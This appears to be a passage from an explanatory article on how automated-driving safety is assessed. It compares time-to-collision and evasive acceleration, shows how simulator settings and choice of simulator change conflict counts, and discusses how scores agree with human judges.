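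The percentages of correct warnings would be far lower on the road, because they depend on how many safe sequences the test includes. The 100-Car data had 180 dangerous sequences and 129 safe ones, so a system that always gave a warning would be right 58 percent of the time. Two-dimensional TTC was hardly better, with 65 percent of its warnings correct when it was set to catch 90 percent of the dangerous sequences. If only one sequence in 10,000 were dangerous, more than 99 in 100 warnings would be false, even with a score that caught 90 percent of dangerous sequences and gave false alarms in just 1 percent of safe ones. The safe 100-Car sequences were also easy to recognise, since the researchers excluded any with braking above 1.5 m/s².

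Li, Zhong and colleagues also trained a version of their program only on conflicts from the driving simulator MetaDrive, with the Intelligent Driver Model controlling all the cars on roads that included ramps and roundabouts. On real events, this version scored about 0.20 on a scale where guessing gives 0.05 and perfect separation gives 1. The version trained on real data scored 0.97. Adding simulated conflicts raised the score from 0.71 to about 0.84 when real ones were scarce, but made almost no difference when real data were plentiful. The patterns that precede a conflict between simulated drivers evidently differ from those that precede a real crash.

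### Same danger, different ending

Some of TTC's failures come from its formula, and better physics can fix them without learning from data. In *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate the smallest constant relative acceleration between the two cars, in any direction, that would avoid a collision. This *evasive acceleration* extends required deceleration to include steering as well as braking.

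Researchers compared 658 reconstructed crashes with 44,180 potential conflicts from Germany, China and the United States that did not end in a crash. In 93 percent of comparisons, evasive acceleration was higher at a moment from the last 1.5 seconds before a crash than at its peak in a randomly chosen harmless conflict. For the other measures, the figure ranged from 46 to 87 percent. The crashes and the harmless conflicts came from different datasets, so differences in how the movements were reconstructed may explain part of the separation.

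In one merge at an intersection, two versions of TTC reached their lowest values, 1.4 and 1.6 seconds, when the driver had already braked enough that the cars needed only 0.07 m/s² of further evasive acceleration. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, the first version would count that moment as a near miss, although the driver had practically resolved the conflict.

Evasive acceleration in this merge peaked at 1.21 m/s². In a side-impact crash in Hunan, China, it was 1.25 m/s² at 1.7 seconds before impact. The two situations were about equally dangerous at those moments, but in the merge a driver braked, and in Hunan nobody took effective action in time. No measure of the cars' positions and speeds at those moments could have distinguished them. Near misses among human drivers can still predict crashes on average if people fail to respond at a fairly steady rate, but an automated driver may fail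 to respond at a quite different rate.

### Does the link hold for automated drivers?

An automated car can safely accept margins that would be dangerous for a person. Suppose it is 6 metres behind another car and closing at 5 m/s, so TTC is 1.2 seconds. If it reacts in 0.2 seconds, it needs to brake at only 2.5 m/s². A person who took one second to react would need 12.5 m/s², which is beyond ordinary brakes. If the car planned this approach and its sensors work, this near miss is weak evidence of crash risk, although it may alarm the other driver.

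The opposite case, in which a program has excellent margins in every run except the one where it crashes, is more worrying. This can happen when a car approaches a roundabout and its sensors miss a circulating vehicle. Four seconds before impact, TTC is 4 seconds, the same as in many routine approaches. It then falls steadily to zero because the car doesn't respond. If the tester calculates TTC from the car's own list of detected objects, there is no warning, because the other vehicle isn't on the list.

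The roundabout test of Autoware.Universe shows that this can happen even with perfect perception. The software collided in some of its joining runs, yet every measurable PET was at least 4.5 seconds. An extreme value model fitted to those margins would predict practically no crashes, since there were no progressively closer calls between the wide margins and the collisions. The testers chose difficult cases, so the proportions would differ in ordinary traffic, but the gap between wide margins and collisions would probably remain.

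A tester could adapt the near-miss measure to the automated driver being tested. *PRISMA* (2023) derives near-miss measures as probabilities and can use a model of an automated driver in place of a human one. That helps with reaction times, but it captures sensing errors only if the model includes them. A tester could check more directly by comparing near misses with crashes for the same software over many miles, and repeating the comparison after major updates, since an update can change how the software fails. As a smaller step, NIST, the US standards institute, plans to connect a real research vehicle to CARLA and check whether measurements from simulation are meaningful on real systems.

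### Fewer conflicts by assumption

Simulations of automated traffic often show fewer conflicts than simulations of human traffic, including at roundabouts. These studies typically represent automated cars with the simulator's human driver model, using different settings such as a shorter reaction time or steadier speed. The lower number of conflicts can therefore result almost entirely from those settings.

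Suppose two cars approach a roundabout at 10 m/s. The first brakes at 4 m/s² to stop at the yield line, and the second brakes equally hard after its reaction time.

| Second car | Headway | Reaction time | Smallest TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human settings | 1.0 s | 0.8 s | 1.0 s |
| Automated, same headway | 1.0 s | 0.3 s | 6.0 s |
| Automated, shorter headway | 0.4 s | 0.3 s | 1.0 s |

With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, the faster reaction removes the conflict and the shorter headway brings it back. A researcher who chose the second row would report that automation makes roundabout approaches safer, and one who chose the third would find no benefit, but neither result is evidence about real driving software.

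The choice of simulator matters too. FHWA's researchers modelled the same American junctions in four programs, with the same layout, traffic and signals but each program's own driving model. These are the conflict counts for three junctions in the morning peak, from one simulation run each:

| | Atlanta, Briarcliff Road | Atlanta, Roswell Road | Grand Rapids |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISSIM | 85 | 181 | 59 |
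| AIMSUN | 271 | 997 | 128 |
| PARAMICS | 427 | 565 | 46 |
| TEXAS | 2,178 | 2,242 | 138 |
| Real crashes per year | 28 | 92 | 33 |

For the Briarcliff Road junction, TEXAS produced 26 times as many conflicts as VISSIM. That difference is much larger than a halving, so a claim that automation halves conflicts needs support from several simulators. The four simulators agree on the order of the junctions, which supports using conflicts to rank places even when the counts mean little. But all four predicted more conflicts at Briarcliff Road than at Grand Rapids, which had slightly more real crashes with about half the traffic.

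More cautious settings don't reliably reduce conflicts either. Raising the gap that drivers required from 4 to 5 seconds lowered the conflict count at only 46 percent of the 83 Canadian junctions. Cars waiting for a longer gap held up those behind, which then changed lanes abruptly. A 2006 thesis, *Field validation for surrogate safety assessment methodology (SSAM) using a multi-purpose micro-simulation*, also found that conflict counts varied considerably with the settings, and that VISSIM's cars sometimes changed lanes abruptly for no clear reason.

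### Agreement with human judges

Without crash data, a tester can at least check whether a score agrees with people's opinion of the driving. *Quantitative Evaluation of Autonomous Driving in CARLA* presents a score called QED, which covers lane keeping, weaving, speed limits and collisions. Its average correlation with human evaluators was 0.96 in the easier comparisons and 0.82 in harder ones, where evaluators had to weigh different kinds of bad driving against each other. The 0.82 was slightly higher than the correlation between the evaluators themselves.

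The second figure shows how much people disagree. According to ORNL, the US national laboratory that developed QED, people are good at noticing bad driving but have no training in measuring it or in deciding whether, say, weaving is worse than speeding. A score can closely match the average opinion and still conflict with many individual judgments.

*S2O* (2024) points out that staying close to a human driver's path doesn't necessarily mean driving well, because human drivers make mistakes too. In the *DriveJudge* comparison, people preferred the plan that was further from the human driver's in about 30 percent of pairs.

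Agreement with human judges also cannot replace crash records, because people can only rate what they see. Someone who watched only the collision-free runs in which Autoware.Universe joined the roundabout would probably call the software timid, and would have little reason to expect a crash.
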